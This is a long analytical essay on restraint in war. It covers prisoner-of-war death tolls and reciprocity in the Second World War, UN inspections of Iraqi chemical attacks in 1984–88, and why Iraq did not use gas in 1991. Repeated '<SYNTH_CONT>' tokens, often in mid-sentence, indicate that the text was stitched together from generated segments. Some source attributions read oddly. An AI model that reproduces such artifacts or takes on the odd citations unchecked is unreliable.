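The German historian Christian Streit estimated in 1978 that Germany took 5.73 million Soviet prisoners and that about 3.3 million of them died. In 1981 the prosecutor Alfred Streim reached lower figures, about 5.3 million taken and at least 2.5 million dead, but even by his count nearly half died. Otto, Keller and Nagel (2014), in *Radzieccy jeńcy wojenni*, write that historians still have no satisfactory figure for how many were captured or how many died. The disagreement is partly about who was a prisoner. German units counted some men of military age who had never joined the army. The official Russian count of 4.6 million soldiers missing or captured leaves out many of those men, but includes soldiers whose deaths in battle went unrecorded.

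Missing men make an even larger difference to the figures for Germans in Soviet hands. The historian Edele, in *Take (No) Prisoners!*, cites Soviet records of 2.4 million registered German prisoners. At 15 per cent, the lowest death rate in Morrow's range, about 360,000 of them would have died. A West German commission in the 1970s estimated that 3.1 million men fell into Soviet hands and 1.1 million died. Many of the extra 700,000 had disappeared in the east. Some died in battle, and others died after surrendering but before anyone registered them. Edele notes that it is still very unclear what happened to prisoners on the way to the camps, because access to Russian security archives is highly restricted.

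The counts for American, British and Dutch prisoners come from the Tokyo war crimes tribunal and match Morrow's death rates of 4 per cent in German hands and 27 per cent in Japanese hands. The Japanese figure excludes Chinese soldiers, whom the Japanese army generally refused to recognise as prisoners of war.

Tufts University's *Soviet Union*, a case study of German prisoners, cites an estimate of 63,815 German deaths in Western hands. About 40,000 died under American control on German soil, and nearly 22,000 died in France. Most of the deaths in American custody came in crowded open-air camps in 1945, after millions of Germans had surrendered within a few weeks. The US Army classed many of these men as "disarmed enemy forces" so that it didn't have to feed them on the convention's scale. By then Germany no longer held any Allied prisoners it could retaliate against. The timing fits the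 idea that reciprocity had protected German prisoners earlier in the war, but it doesn't prove it, because food was also short across Europe.

### How each side checked the other

In the First World War the rules on prisoners were vague, and governments negotiated the details while they fought. Late in the war, German rations for prisoners fell as low as half a pound of bread a day, and many British, French and American prisoners survived on parcels from home. The 1929 convention replaced most of this bargaining with one detailed standard for wars between its members.

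It also gave each government a way to find out what was happening in the enemy's camps. When Germany captured a British airman, for example, its prisoner-of-war bureau sent his name to the Red Cross in Geneva, which told London. He could write home and receive food parcels, and a spokesman chosen by the prisoners signed for the parcels. Switzerland served as the "protecting power", a neutral state that looks after one enemy's interests in the other's territory. Its inspectors could visit his camp and talk to him without a guard present, and they did the same for German prisoners in Britain. A missing name or a refused visit was therefore a warning sign even when no one had seen a crime.

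Morrow argues that neutral inspectors give governments information they can trust, which lets them overlook minor breaches and respond only to serious ones. Armies also punish their own offenders, which is better than leaving the enemy to take revenge on the prisoners it holds. Inspectors couldn't watch a battlefield, though. The convention also let a captor try prisoners under its own military law, so German courts could punish an insult to Hitler far more harshly than a British court would have punished a similar offence.

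The convention also required governments to send home seriously sick and wounded prisoners. Britain and Germany tried to arrange an exchange in October 1941, but it stalled because Germany wanted a trade of equal value and would have received far fewer men than Britain. The convention had been written to prevent that kind of bargaining, and the war secretary, David Margesson, reminded the House of Commons that the article applied "without regard to rank or numbers" (Hansard, 1941). The first exchange between the two countries didn't take place until October 1943.

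Fear for prisoners in enemy hands influenced even murder cases. When Nazi prisoners in American camps murdered fellow Germans they considered disloyal, American courts sentenced the killers to death, but the United States didn't hang them until after the war.

In the Pacific this system of checks barely worked, and without inspections Japan's promise to apply the convention did little. Japan hadn't ratified the convention, but it agreed with the United States to apply it. A telegram about prisoners' mail from Welles, the American under-secretary of state, mentions the agreement. Japan then refused the Red Cross access to the soldiers it had captured in the first months of the war, and the Allies took months, sometimes years, to learn how it was treating them. American submarines even sank Japanese ships that were carrying American prisoners.

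### Tests in the West

In August 1942 Canadian troops raided the French port of Dieppe and tied the hands of some of the Germans they captured. Germany responded in October by shackling about 1,400 prisoners, most of them Canadians. Britain and Canada shackled the same number of Germans, and Germany then tripled its total. Switzerland proposed that both sides stop. Britain agreed and unshackled its prisoners in December, but Germany continued for almost another year.

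Both governments broke the convention's ban on reprisals, and the British reprisal gained nothing. But the dispute stayed limited to shackles. It ended because Britain stopped without waiting for Germany, whereas strict tit for tat would have kept it going.

Hitler made a more serious exception that October, when he ordered his troops to kill captured commandos, even those in uniform. He argued that Britain and America would always find volunteers for raids if the men could count on surrendering safely. PHDN (1946), a French website on Holocaust history, reproduces his argument from the Nuremberg trial record. Alfred Jodl, the armed forces' chief of operations, said at Nuremberg that he had softened the order by not telling Hitler when units failed to carry it out. That may be true, but he was on trial for his life. German troops did kill commandos, including a group of American soldiers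 who landed in northern Italy. Jodl admitted in court that this was murder.

In March 1944, 76 Allied airmen tunnelled out of a camp at Sagan in Silesia, and the Gestapo shot 50 of those it recaptured. The convention allowed only minor punishments for escaping. TracesOfWar's *Hearing Wilhelm Keitel 5* quotes the British prosecutor at Nuremberg as saying that a German general had protested to Keitel, the head of the armed forces high command, that escape was "not a dishonorable offense". Inspections hadn't prevented the murders, but a Swiss inspector learned of them when he visited the camp in April, so Britain knew within weeks. Britain promised to punish the killers after the war and didn't shoot any Germans in return.

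Hitler came closest to abandoning the convention in February 1945. Minutes of his conferences, quoted in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for IMT* (1946), record that he wanted to denounce it because the Western powers were also breaking international law by bombing civilians. He thought this would show the enemy that Germany would fight by every means and spur Germans to resist to the utmost. Jodl told the court that Hitler also wanted to stop German soldiers in the west from deserting in the expectation of good treatment.

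Admiral Dönitz, by then head of the navy, advised against it. According to the minutes, he thought it "better to carry out the measures considered necessary without warning" and so keep up appearances abroad. Jodl gave similar advice in writing, arguing that denouncing the convention would make Germany look guilty, as it had in 1914, and that keeping it need not interfere with the war. If Britain sank a hospital ship, he wrote, Germany could sink a British one and call it a mistake. Hitler dropped the idea.

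Jodl told the court that he had used only practical arguments because Hitler would have dismissed moral or legal ones as "empty talk". This is plausible, and the British planners who answered Churchill about gas in 1944 may also have kept to practical arguments. But the passages read out in court were about Germany's reputation, not the safety of German prisoners in Allied hands, so they are weak evidence that fear of reprisals saved the convention. Hitler's own motive is more revealing, because harsh treatment of Germans in Allied camps would have served his purpose by frightening his soldiers into fighting on.

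### Why there was no restraint in the East

Morrow writes that the Soviet Union stayed out of the 1929 convention because it objected to rules that let captors treat officers better than other soldiers. In October 1941, the American ambassador reported in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Steinhardt) to the Secretary of State* that Soviet officials also resented Switzerland, where the convention had been signed, for refusing to recognise their government. The officials told American Red Cross representatives that joining was unnecessary because the Soviet Union already treated German prisoners far better than Germany treated Soviet prisoners.

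At first the Soviet government seemed willing to follow some rules. On 1 July 1941 it issued regulations on prisoners, and German counter-intelligence officers who obtained a copy judged them roughly in line with the Hague rules of 1907. On 17 July it offered, through Sweden, to observe the Hague rules if Germany did the same, but Germany didn't accept.

On 6 June, before the invasion, the German high command had already ordered troops to shoot captured Soviet political officers, or commissars. According to the Nuremberg judgment, reproduced by PHDN, Jodl had written on a draft that the killings should be presented as retaliation. He later called this an attempt to get round the order, but it would also have made a planned crime look like a response to Soviet conduct.

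Germany held about 3.35 million Soviet prisoners by the end of 1941, and 2 million died within a few months, according to *Soviet prisoners of war* by nsdoku, Munich's documentation centre on Nazism. The army kept many of them in open fields through the autumn and cut their rations in October. In November its quartermaster general said that prisoners who weren't working "are to starve". The SS also shot prisoners it identified as Jews or political enemies. The Munich centre puts the number shot at 30,000, but many historians give much higher figures.

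German officials argued that the convention didn't protect Soviet prisoners because the Soviet Union hadn't joined it. They were right about the convention, but general international law still bound Germany. Admiral Canaris, the head of German military intelligence, made this point in a protest of 15 September 1941, writing that since the 18th century captivity had been "neither revenge nor punishment" but only protective custody. The Nuremberg judges later agreed with him and rejected the German defence as "quite without foundation" (reproduced by PHDN). In his own explanation at the trial, Keitel cited the Soviet failure to ratify, but also "ideological conceptions regarding the conduct of the war" (TracesOfWar, *Morning session April 5, part 1*).

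The United States tried to arrange a deal. In the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Steinhardt)*, a telegram of 7 November 1941, Secretary of State Cordell Hull suggested that the Soviet Union join the convention at once, promise to apply it if Germany did, or sign a separate agreement with Germany that copied its terms without mentioning Geneva. The last option would have let the Soviet government avoid dealing with the Swiss, but none of the three was adopted.

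By then Moscow was also turning down help. In December 1941 a deputy of Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov advised him to release a list of German prisoners to protect the country's reputation. RFE/RL's *'Do Not Respond'* reports that Molotov refused because the Germans were breaking the rules, and marked almost all later Red Cross letters "Do Not Respond". In 1942 Romania offered to free the 1,018 Soviet prisoners in the worst condition in exchange for a list of Romanians held by the Soviets, but received no answer.

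The historian Konstantin Bogoslavsky, who studied the letters, thinks the Soviet government wanted its soldiers to believe that captivity meant death. Stalin's Order 270 of August 1941, which called soldiers who surrendered traitors, fits this explanation. In his memoir *Instead of arms*, Folke Bernadotte of the Swedish Red Cross attributed the Soviet refusals to knowledge of how badly Germany treated Soviet prisoners. Molotov's note about German violations supports Bernadotte's explanation, though both motives could have been at work.

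Red Army soldiers also killed many German prisoners. Edele found no central order to do so, and found the killings less common than the Germans believed. They increased in the autumn of 1941, when many soldiers thought Stalin had ordered them to kill every German, and declined after February 1942, when the government reversed that signal. The German army nevertheless remained convinced that Stalin had ordered his troops to take no prisoners. This fits Legro's account of how armed services interpret ambiguous incidents.

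### Law, hostages or war aims

Morrow's explanation starts with the law. If ratification signals an intention to comply, he would expect the worst treatment to involve at least one country outside the convention, as it did in the Second World War. But the death rates alone can't confirm this. Britain and Germany had both ratified, each held the other's soldiers, and Nazi racial ideology was less hostile to the British than to Slavs. All three conditions were missing on the eastern front in 1941, so law, hostages and ideology could each explain the difference in death rates.

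Germany's treatment of Polish soldiers is a better test. Poland had ratified the convention, but Germany mistreated the soldiers it captured there in 1939, claiming that the Polish state no longer existed. Other Poles escaped and fought in units under British command. Britain warned Germany to treat these men, if captured, as Commonwealth soldiers. Germany did so, holding them in the same camps as British prisoners, where they received the same parcels. It kept them apart from the Poles captured in 1939, even when the Red Cross urged it to combine the two groups.

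Nazi ideology regarded both groups as Slavs, and both came from a country that had ratified the Convention, but only one was protected by a government that held German prisoners. Most Jewish soldiers from the British army also survived German captivity, while the SS shot Jewish soldiers from the Red Army. In 1945, though, the Germans sent a group of American prisoners, many of them Jewish, to a slave labour camp at Berga. Still, the German prisoners in Western hands, who were in effect hostages, seem to have limited how far the Nazis acted on their ideology against Western prisoners.

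Numbers can show why the same threat failed in the East. Retaliation deters a government from mistreating prisoners when

its own men in enemy hands × the harm it sees in each man's mistreatment > enemy prisoners it holds × the gain from mistreating each

In late 1941 the Soviet Union held perhaps one German for every hundred Soviet soldiers in German hands. The threat of retaliation would have deterred Germany only if it had cared a hundred times more about the mistreatment of one German prisoner than about what it gained by starving one Soviet prisoner. A government that regards its captured men as traitors may see no harm in their mistreatment, and then holding more of them would not deter it. Stalin came close to this position in 1941, as did Japan, which taught its soldiers that a man who surrendered was dead to his family. In Britain, by contrast, *Hidden presences* (Wylie, 2025) describes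 how prisoners' families gained an influential voice during the First World War.

This makes war aims the best explanation for the eastern death rate. Germany was fighting to destroy the Soviet state and take its land and food, so it expected to gain from letting prisoners die. Neither the law nor Nazi ideology later changed, but when Germany began to need labour, it improved the food and accommodation of Soviet prisoners in its mines, because starving men could not do useful work. On Streit's figures, 2 million Soviet prisoners died in the first months and about 1.3 million in the three years after the first winter.

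Morrow accepts that culture matters but doubts that it can explain everything. Japan treated Russian prisoners well in 1904–05 and German prisoners well in the First World War, partly to win sympathy from the Western powers, but abused prisoners a generation later. Values probably mattered more on the American side of the Pacific war. American soldiers often killed Japanese who tried to surrender, but the army followed the convention for those who reached its camps. Because Japan mistreated American prisoners, reciprocity would have allowed the United States to treat Japanese prisoners worse. However, it held few of them, so treating them well took few resources.

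## United Nations inspections: Iraqi chemical weapons in the Iran–Iraq War

Neutral inspectors checked on prisoners in the Second World War, but the Geneva Protocol did not appoint anyone to check for the use of gas. The United Nations took on that job after Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980 and began using chemical weapons. Between 1984 and 1988, UN Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar sent eight missions of specialists to investigate. They proved that Iraq had broken the Protocol, but Iraq went on to use more gas than before.

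Iran joined the Geneva Protocol's ban on the use of chemical weapons in 1929 and Iraq joined in 1931 (SIPRI, 1984). Iraq joined with a reservation that freed it from the ban if an enemy broke it, according to Simonen (2017), in *Chemical weapons, Ayatollah Khomeini and Islamic law*. The reservation did not excuse Iraq, because Iran had no chemical weapons when the war began.

### From emergency defence to planned attack

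Iraq turned to gas when the war went against it. By 1982 Iran had recaptured almost all its territory and was preparing to attack Iraq with massed infantry. *Iran-Iraq*, a secret CIA assessment from November 1986, describes Iraq's first uses of gas. Iraq used tear gas several times in 1982 and a little mustard gas in August 1983. In November 1983 it used much more mustard gas, which caused several hundred casualties and helped to stop an Iranian attack. On 17 March 1984 it dropped tabun, the nerve agent that Germany had kept in storage throughout the Second World War. The CIA called this the first use of a nerve agent in a conventional battle.

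For the next two years Iraq used gas mainly to blunt Iranian offensives, and often used it badly. Pilots dropped bombs from high altitude to protect themselves, sometimes in daylight or with the wind blowing towards their own troops. In February and March 1986 Iraq used an estimated 100 tons or more of gas and caused about 8,000 casualties, but the Iranians kept advancing. CIA analysts doubted that gas would do much to decide the war.

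They were too sceptical, because Iraq learned to combine gas with its own attacks. In April 1988 it bombarded Iranian troops on the al-Faw peninsula with sarin, another nerve agent, and retook the peninsula in 36 hours. Within four months it had regained everything it had lost since 1983 (Asadzade, 2024, *Iraq once devastated Iran with chemical weapons as the world stood by*). Iraqi troops also greatly outnumbered the Iranians by then, so gas was only part of the reason. But in a memo to the director of the CIA, *Iraq -- Likely Increased Use of Chemical Warfare*, Charles Allen (1988) wrote of growing evidence that gas had "contributed significantly" to the victory at al-Faw.

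Iraq broke the rules while it was losing, which Morrow's theory does not explain well. But it used gas most heavily when it was winning and Iran was least able to respond.

Iraq also attacked civilians. In June 1987 its aircraft bombed the Iranian town of Sardasht, killing 130 people and injuring 8,000 by Asadzade's figures. In March 1988 they gassed Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq that Iranian troops and Kurdish rebels had just captured. Iran reported more than 5,500 deaths there, while a Kurdish researcher listed about 3,200 names. The chemical weapons researcher Jean Pascal Zanders gives both figures in *Allegations of Iranian Use of Chemical Weapons in the 1980–88 Gulf War*, a series on his website, The Trench.

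Estimates for the whole war vary even more. Common Dreams (2015), an American opinion site, gives 20,000 Iranians killed and 100,000 severely injured. Zanders cites an Iranian doctor who estimated in 1989 that cyanide had killed about 500 Iranians, roughly a tenth of all deaths from gas, which implies a total of about 5,000. Some of the difference may come from survivors who died after 1989.

### What the inspectors collected

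Iran first complained to the UN about gas on 3 November 1983. The first mission arrived on 13 March 1984, with one specialist each from Sweden, Spain, Australia and Switzerland. The UN Security Council's *Report of the Specialists Appointed by the Secretary-General to Investigate Allegations* (1984) describes their work. Near the front they examined bombs with steel casings one or two millimetres thick, too thin for a good explosive bomb. Each held about 49 kilograms of liquid and had a fuse that could burst it in the air. Iranian volunteers removed the fuse from an unexploded bomb, then drew samples under the specialists' supervision. Laboratories in Sweden and Switzerland identified the liquid as mustard gas.

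The evidence for tabun was weakened because Iranian officials supplied the sample and the specialists had no time to see the bomb that it had reportedly leaked from, which the officials said was dropped the day before. But both laboratories found tabun, and six patients from the same attack had symptoms of nerve agent poisoning.

The specialists unanimously concluded that chemical bombs had been dropped, but did not identify who had dropped them. Pérez de Cuéllar had asked them only whether chemical weapons had been used in Iran, and if so, which kinds and how much. Iraq, which had opposed the mission, suggested that Iran had fabricated the evidence.

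The missions first named Iraq as the user of chemical weapons in March 1986. The French text of their findings, the UN Security Council's *Rapport de la mission envoyée par le Secrétaire général* (1986), describes how inspectors used a portable detector to find traces of mustard gas in two-week-old bomb craters, despite heavy rain. They also took contaminated soil from beside a field hospital that had been bombed the previous day. Nine wounded Iraqi soldiers told them that Iraqi aircraft had caused their injuries while bombing Iranian positions. A captured Iraqi pilot said he had flown two "special missions" with chemical bombs, and correctly described their colour, markings and weight.

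The specialists thought the pilot spoke freely, and his account agreed with those of the soldiers, although a prisoner may say what his captors want and the Iranians could have told him what the bombs looked like. Iraq could have offered evidence of its own, but it declined a visit and told the UN to deal with the conflict as a whole instead of its "secondary" aspects.

### What the Security Council said

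The Security Council responded to the first mission within days. On 30 March 1984, at a ten-minute meeting, its president read a statement saying that members "strongly condemn" the use of chemical weapons. In the statement, recorded in the UN Security Council's *2524th Meeting* (1984), members urged "both parties" to obey humanitarian law but did not say which side had used the weapons.

Iran's mission to the United Nations quotes the later findings and replies in its *Letter dated 30 July 2002 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.* (2002). Iran was a party to the war, so the letter's quotations are more useful than its commentary.

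| Mission | Main finding | Council's reply |
|---|---|---|
| March 1984, Iran | Bombs with mustard gas and tabun; user not named | Statement condemning the use; user not named |
| April 1985, European hospitals | Iranian soldiers with mustard gas injuries | Statement that members were "appalled"; user not named |
| February–March 1986, Iran | Iraqi forces used chemical weapons | Statement condemning use by Iraqi forces |
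| April 1987, Iran and Iraq | Iraqi forces used them again; civilians and Iraqi soldiers also injured | Statement of dismay, again naming Iraqi forces |
| March–April 1988, Iran and Iraq | Chemical injuries in both countries, many of them to civilians in Iran | Resolution 612, in May, telling both sides to refrain |
| July 1988, Iran | Use against Iranians more intense and frequent | Resolution 620, in August, condemning the use; user not named |
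| July 1988, Iraq | No confirmation of Iraq's claim that Iran had used gas | None specifically about this claim |
| August 1988, Iran | Bombs like the earlier Iraqi ones used on civilians at Oshnaviyeh | Resolution 620, as above |

The Security Council first named Iraq as a user of chemical weapons on 21 March 1986, more than two years after Iran's first complaint. It did so in a presidential statement, which has less legal weight than a resolution. A month earlier, in resolution 582, it had only "deplored" the use of chemical weapons, along with the start and continuation of the war. The Council never named Iraq as the user in a wartime resolution and never imposed sanctions for the gas attacks.

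In the repeated game, a victim that cannot retaliate needs somebody else to punish the violator. The cost to a government that is thinking of using gas is then roughly

chance that others prove it × penalty if they do

By March 1986 the missions had removed most of the uncertainty about who had broken the rule, but they could not make other governments willing to act, and there was still little chance that any would. The CIA's analysts drew the same conclusion that November. Because the political costs had been "so small", they doubted that Iraq would give up gas in the foreseeable future.

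### Why other governments did so little

Many governments feared an Iranian victory more than they disliked Iraq's use of chemical weapons. Iran's revolutionary government was hostile to the United States and to the Arab monarchies of the Gulf, and Western officials saw Iraq as a counterweight.

The United States also knew more than it told the UN. The Gazette's *America helped Saddam Hussein as he gassed Iran, CIA files show* (2013), a reprint of a Foreign Policy investigation, reports that the CIA had firm evidence of Iraqi chemical attacks from 1983. In late 1987 American analysts warned that Iran might capture Basra, Iraq's main southern city, and win the war. President Reagan wrote on their report, "An Iranian victory is unacceptable." His government then gave Iraq satellite images and details of Iranian troops, supply depots and air defences. Iraq used gas before four major offensives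 in 1988 that relied on this intelligence.

Nelson objects in the Iran Times that the files show the United States helped Iraq defend itself while Iraq was using gas, not that it helped Iraq use gas. That is a fair reading. The evidence that American officers expected Iraq to use gas comes mostly from one of them, Rick Francona, then a military attaché in Baghdad. He told Foreign Policy that the Iraqis never announced their plans to use nerve gas, but "We already knew." He had little reason to invent an admission that embarrassed his own service.

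Iraq bought much of what it needed for its gas programme from Western companies between 1980 and 1984, before governments restricted exports of the raw chemicals. The CIA judged in 1986 that the restrictions had slowed the programme and raised its cost but would not stop it, because Iraq already had most of its equipment and was using front companies. Iraq was then making an estimated six tons or more of mustard gas a day. Wilson Center's *Part III*, an article based on captured Iraqi files, points out that the controls obstructed Iran, which started buying later. The main practical measure against chemical warfare therefore also made it harder for Iran, the victim, to build a deterrent.

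### Blaming Iran for Halabja

On 23 March 1988, a week after the attack on Halabja, a US State Department spokesman said that Iraq appeared to have used gas but that Iran might have fired chemical shells too. Later American accounts blamed Iran for most of the deaths, on the grounds that the victims seemed to have died from a cyanide compound, which Iraq was not known to use.

Zanders gives several reasons to reject this. Sarin can produce similar symptoms, and tabun releases cyanide when it breaks down or burns. Killing thousands of people with cyanide shells would have required large stocks and many rocket launchers, and there is hardly any evidence that Iran had such a force. The best evidence is an Iraqi intelligence telex of 11 April 1988 that mentions a video of "the Iraqi chemical attack on Halabja". Kurds took it from a government building during their uprising after the Gulf War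 of 1991. The captured files that the Wilson Center article examines contain no attempt to blame Iran either.

The UN could have helped settle at the time who was responsible for the chemical attack on Halabja, but it sent only a doctor to Iran and no weapons experts to examine bomb fragments in the town. He confirmed that patients had chemical injuries but could not say who had caused them. The claim that Iran was responsible persisted, and a former CIA analyst repeated it before the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, according to the Wilson Center's *Part I*.

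### Why Iran largely held back

Iran could not have retaliated on a significant scale for most of the war. Zanders writes that its chemical programme began late and could not have become advanced before the ceasefire of August 1988. In February 1986 Iran hinted to the UN that it might use gas too unless somebody stopped Iraq, though it added that the Protocol banned chemical weapons unconditionally. In December 1987 Prime Minister Mir-Hossein Mousavi announced that Iran was making chemical weapons. A few days later he said it would do so only when Islam allowed it and Iran had no choice.

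The Iraqi files list eight Iranian gas attacks between April 1987 and May 1988, six of them with mustard gas, as well as others with tear gas. Some of these could have involved Iraqi gas that drifted back, or captured Iraqi shells. But when Iraqi chemists tested a captured Iranian shell, they found mustard gas with a different composition from Iraq's. The files are more credible because they were secret and do not repeat Iraq's public claim that Iran used gas first. Zanders remains doubtful and argues that a few munitions would not amount to a chemical warfare capability. Either way, Iran's use was tiny compared with Iraq's.

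Common Dreams argues that only a religious ban by Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, can explain this restraint. Khomeini and other senior clerics condemned chemical weapons as contrary to Islam. Simonen finds their objections restrained Iran at first but lost influence in the mid-1980s, as Iraq kept using gas, other countries did little and the Revolutionary Guards pressed for a response. Iran later produced chemical weapons, which shows the ban was not absolute.

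Iran may have had a useful amount of gas by late 1987, but it then had new reasons to fear retaliation. From February 1988 Iraq fired 164 long-range missiles at Tehran and other cities, and Iranian leaders expected chemical warheads next. Hashemi Rafsanjani, the acting commander-in-chief, said after Halabja that if Iraq struck the city of Tabriz in the same way, "there would be nothing we could do about it". In July Khomeini accepted a ceasefire and cited Iraq's chemical weapons among his reasons. Iran was also short of money and volunteers.

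The best explanation for Iran's restraint is that it lacked the means to retaliate with chemical weapons until about 1987 and then feared escalation. Religious objections probably also delayed its preparations. Iraqi intelligence worried about a chemical attack on Baghdad, so an earlier Iranian chemical stockpile might have restrained Iraq more than the UN missions did.

In July 2025 an Israeli diplomat alleged that Iran had spent two decades turning pharmaceutical drugs into weapons, according to Fox News' *Iran's shadowy chemical weapons program draws scrutiny*. FDD (2026), a memo from a Washington think tank that favours pressure on Iran, links the alleged work to the wartime programme, whose plants and weapons Iran says it destroyed. These accusations about Iran's postwar conduct come from its opponents and add little to the evidence on the 1980s.

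### Aftermath and the Chemical Weapons Convention

Iraq kept gassing Kurdish villages in the weeks after the ceasefire and refused to admit UN experts. The US Senate voted unanimously for economic sanctions in September 1988, but the bill never became law. The UN specialists had warned in July that continued use of chemical weapons made chemical warfare more likely in future conflicts. GulfLINK (1996), a US military document, states that many developing countries watched Iraq and concluded that chemical weapons could be useful to them too.

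The war also strengthened the case for a stricter treaty, because Iraq had built its factories and stockpiles legally under the Geneva Protocol and could turn inspectors away. The war was not the only cause of the Chemical Weapons Convention, though. Negotiators in Geneva were already working on a treaty when Iran's foreign minister appealed to them in April 1987.

The convention, which countries began signing in January 1993, bans making and keeping chemical weapons as well as using them, whereas the Protocol limited only their use. It came into force in 1997 and added regular inspections of its members by a permanent organisation. Punishing a violator still depends on other governments, and Asadzade notes that chemical attacks have since taken place in Syria and Ukraine despite strong condemnation. Iraq was still outside the convention in 2002, although it had not used its chemical weapons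 in the Gulf War of 1991.

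## Captured Iraqi records: why Iraq did not use chemical weapons in 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove it out in a war from 17 January to 28 February 1991. In the 1980s Iraq had used gas against Iranians and its own Kurds and had faced few consequences. According to an American intelligence estimate on the GulfLINK site, it had about 1,000 tons of mustard gas and possibly hundreds of tons of nerve agents. It had also filled missile warheads and bombs with biological agents. Yet it used none of these weapons against the coalition. Golov (2013), in *Deterrence in the Gulf War*, counts 43 missiles Iraq fired at Israeli cities, none with a chemical or biological warhead.

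Saddam Hussein recorded many of his meetings, and American forces captured the tapes in 2003, so historians studying this decision can listen to Saddam himself. *A Survey of Saddam's Audio Files 1978–2001* (Woods, Palkki and colleagues, 2010) drew on more than 2,300 hours of these recordings, while only 11 minutes exist of Hitler in private meetings. But Golov notes that Saddam told his staff not to document secret weapons projects and appointed a committee to erase records of them. His advisers also seldom risked giving him bad news, so the tapes are better evidence of what Saddam believed than of what his weapons could do.

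### The American threats

President George H. W. Bush wrote to Saddam on 5 January 1991. In the letter, Bush (1991), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, warned that Saddam and his country would "pay a terrible price" for any of three acts:

- using chemical or biological weapons;
- destroying Kuwait's oil fields;
- ordering terrorism against members of the coalition.

On 9 January the US secretary of state, James Baker, met the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, in Geneva. Aziz refused to deliver the letter, but Baker warned him in person that if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, the United States would aim to remove the Iraqi government as well as free Kuwait. Baker did not mention nuclear weapons, but he later wrote that he had deliberately implied they were a possible response. The political scientist Scott Sagan's *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear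 Threats to Deter Biological* (2000) found that the Iraqi minutes of the meeting closely match Baker's account. The letter soon became public, and the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Eases Up on Timing for a Full Pullout* quotes it.

Other American officials were less careful. General Norman Schwarzkopf, the coalition commander, had privately proposed an explicit nuclear threat. On 30 January he told reporters that the rules of the campaign would probably change if Saddam used weapons of mass destruction. Defence Secretary Richard Cheney suggested that Israel might retaliate with unconventional weapons. Vice-President Dan Quayle said he couldn't imagine Bush using chemical or nuclear weapons, then added that the president never ruled out options.

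Quayle's first answer was the accurate one. At Camp David on 24 December, Bush had decided not to use nuclear weapons even if Iraq used gas or germs, and he had also ruled out American chemical weapons. The United States therefore did not plan to retaliate in kind, although the threat of such retaliation had helped to restrain Germany in the Second World War. Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, wrote in their memoirs that they had avoided even unspoken nuclear threats, because it is bad practice to threaten what you don't intend to do. Baker's account of Geneva contradicts theirs.

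Iraq committed two of the three acts that Bush's letter warned against. Saddam ordered terrorist attacks on American targets, and Iraqi special forces set fire to oil wells across Kuwait. Sagan concludes that nobody should assume the letter prevented the use of gas. This is a good argument against crediting the letter, but a weaker one against crediting what Baker said in Geneva, because he tied the removal of the regime specifically to the use of chemical or biological weapons.

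### What Saddam and his advisers said

Saddam had thought for years that chemical weapons could be more useful as a threat than in use. In July 1984 he told air force officers that a special weapon would "lose its value" once they used it, and that it was sometimes better to keep saying "I will bomb you". In March 1987 he reminded colleagues that nobody could use chemical weapons without his order. Recordings from the months around the Gulf War show similar thinking.

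| Date | Meeting | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| November 1990 | Saddam and his inner circle | An adviser suggested publicly threatening to use chemical weapons. Aziz objected that this would give the Americans "an excuse for a nuclear attack". Saddam said Iraq would strike "with everything". |
| 29 December 1990 | Revolutionary Command Council, Iraq's ruling body | Ali Hassan al-Majid opposed putting chemicals in Kuwait's sewers because they would wash away or harm Iraqis. He also complained that lectures on nuclear bombs were frightening the public. |
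| Second week of January 1991 | Saddam, the air force commander and Hussein Kamel, the head of military industry | Saddam wanted germ and chemical weapons ready for use against Riyadh, Jeddah and every Israeli city, but only in a "great necessity". |
| 17 or 18 January 1991 | Saddam, Aziz and others | Iraq would fire conventional warheads at Israel and use other kinds only "in return for the warheads they use". |

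Aziz's remark is the best direct evidence that American nuclear weapons influenced the discussion. He made it well before Bush's letter, so he was worried about a nuclear attack before Bush or Baker had made any specific threat. But he was objecting to a public statement, and nobody on the tape says that Iraq must therefore never use gas. Woods and colleagues also note that al-Majid did not mention American retaliation when he argued against the sewer plan.

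At the January meeting Saddam prepared for the possibility that the Americans might kill him or cut him off. He said he would tell the people holding the weapons that if they could no longer hear his voice, they would hear "somebody else's voice" giving the order. Buch and Sagan (2013), in *Why Saddam never used chemical arms*, call this strong evidence that he delegated the authority to use the weapons. On the tape, though, he describes an order he intends to give, and he may not have given it. If he did, an ordinary air raid on Baghdad could have led to a chemical attack on Tel Aviv or Riyadh without the Americans crossing any line Saddam had drawn.

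He had described one of those lines to visitors from Jordan. In the Wilson Center's *A Meeting of Saddam Hussein with Delegation of the Jordanian Arab Democratic* (1990), a recording that its archive dates to 25 December 1990, he says Iraq would answer an Israeli nuclear attack with nerve gas missiles.

### What Iraqis said afterwards

Several senior Iraqis later said the nuclear threat had deterred Iraq. Wafic al-Samarrai, the wartime head of military intelligence, said his service had told Saddam "very clearly" that the Americans would use nuclear weapons if he used chemical ones. After United Nations inspectors found proof in 1995 that Iraq had made biological warheads, Aziz and other officials said Bush's warning had stopped them from using the weapons.

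Sagan doubts these statements because Iraq wanted sympathy as a victim of Western nuclear threats, and because it was easier for Saddam to tell his officers that he had saved the country from a nuclear attack than that he had feared for his own position. These objections apply better to Aziz, who still served Saddam, than to al-Samarrai, who had fled Iraq and joined the opposition. Al-Samarrai's account deserves more weight, although it also presents him as the adviser who gave the right warning.

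FBI officers questioned Saddam after his capture in December 2003. He told them that the weapons were for defending Iraq's sovereignty, which he said the 1991 war had not threatened. He also claimed not to know that Baker's warning had concerned chemical weapons, which is hard to believe given the Iraqi minutes of the Geneva meeting. *Regime Strategic Intent*, part of the 2004 report by the American-led weapons investigators, records that he answered another American interviewer, "Do you think we are mad?" and added that using the weapons would have discredited the countries that supported Iraq. This explanation is open to doubt, because a prisoner awaiting trial had good reason to present himself as a responsible leader, and because Iraq's supporters had tolerated its gas attacks on Iran.

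### Weighing the explanations

A threat deters only if carrying out the forbidden act makes the punishment more likely. In symbols, using gas looks like a bad choice when

(chance of punishment after using gas − chance of the same punishment anyway) × cost of punishment > gain from using gas

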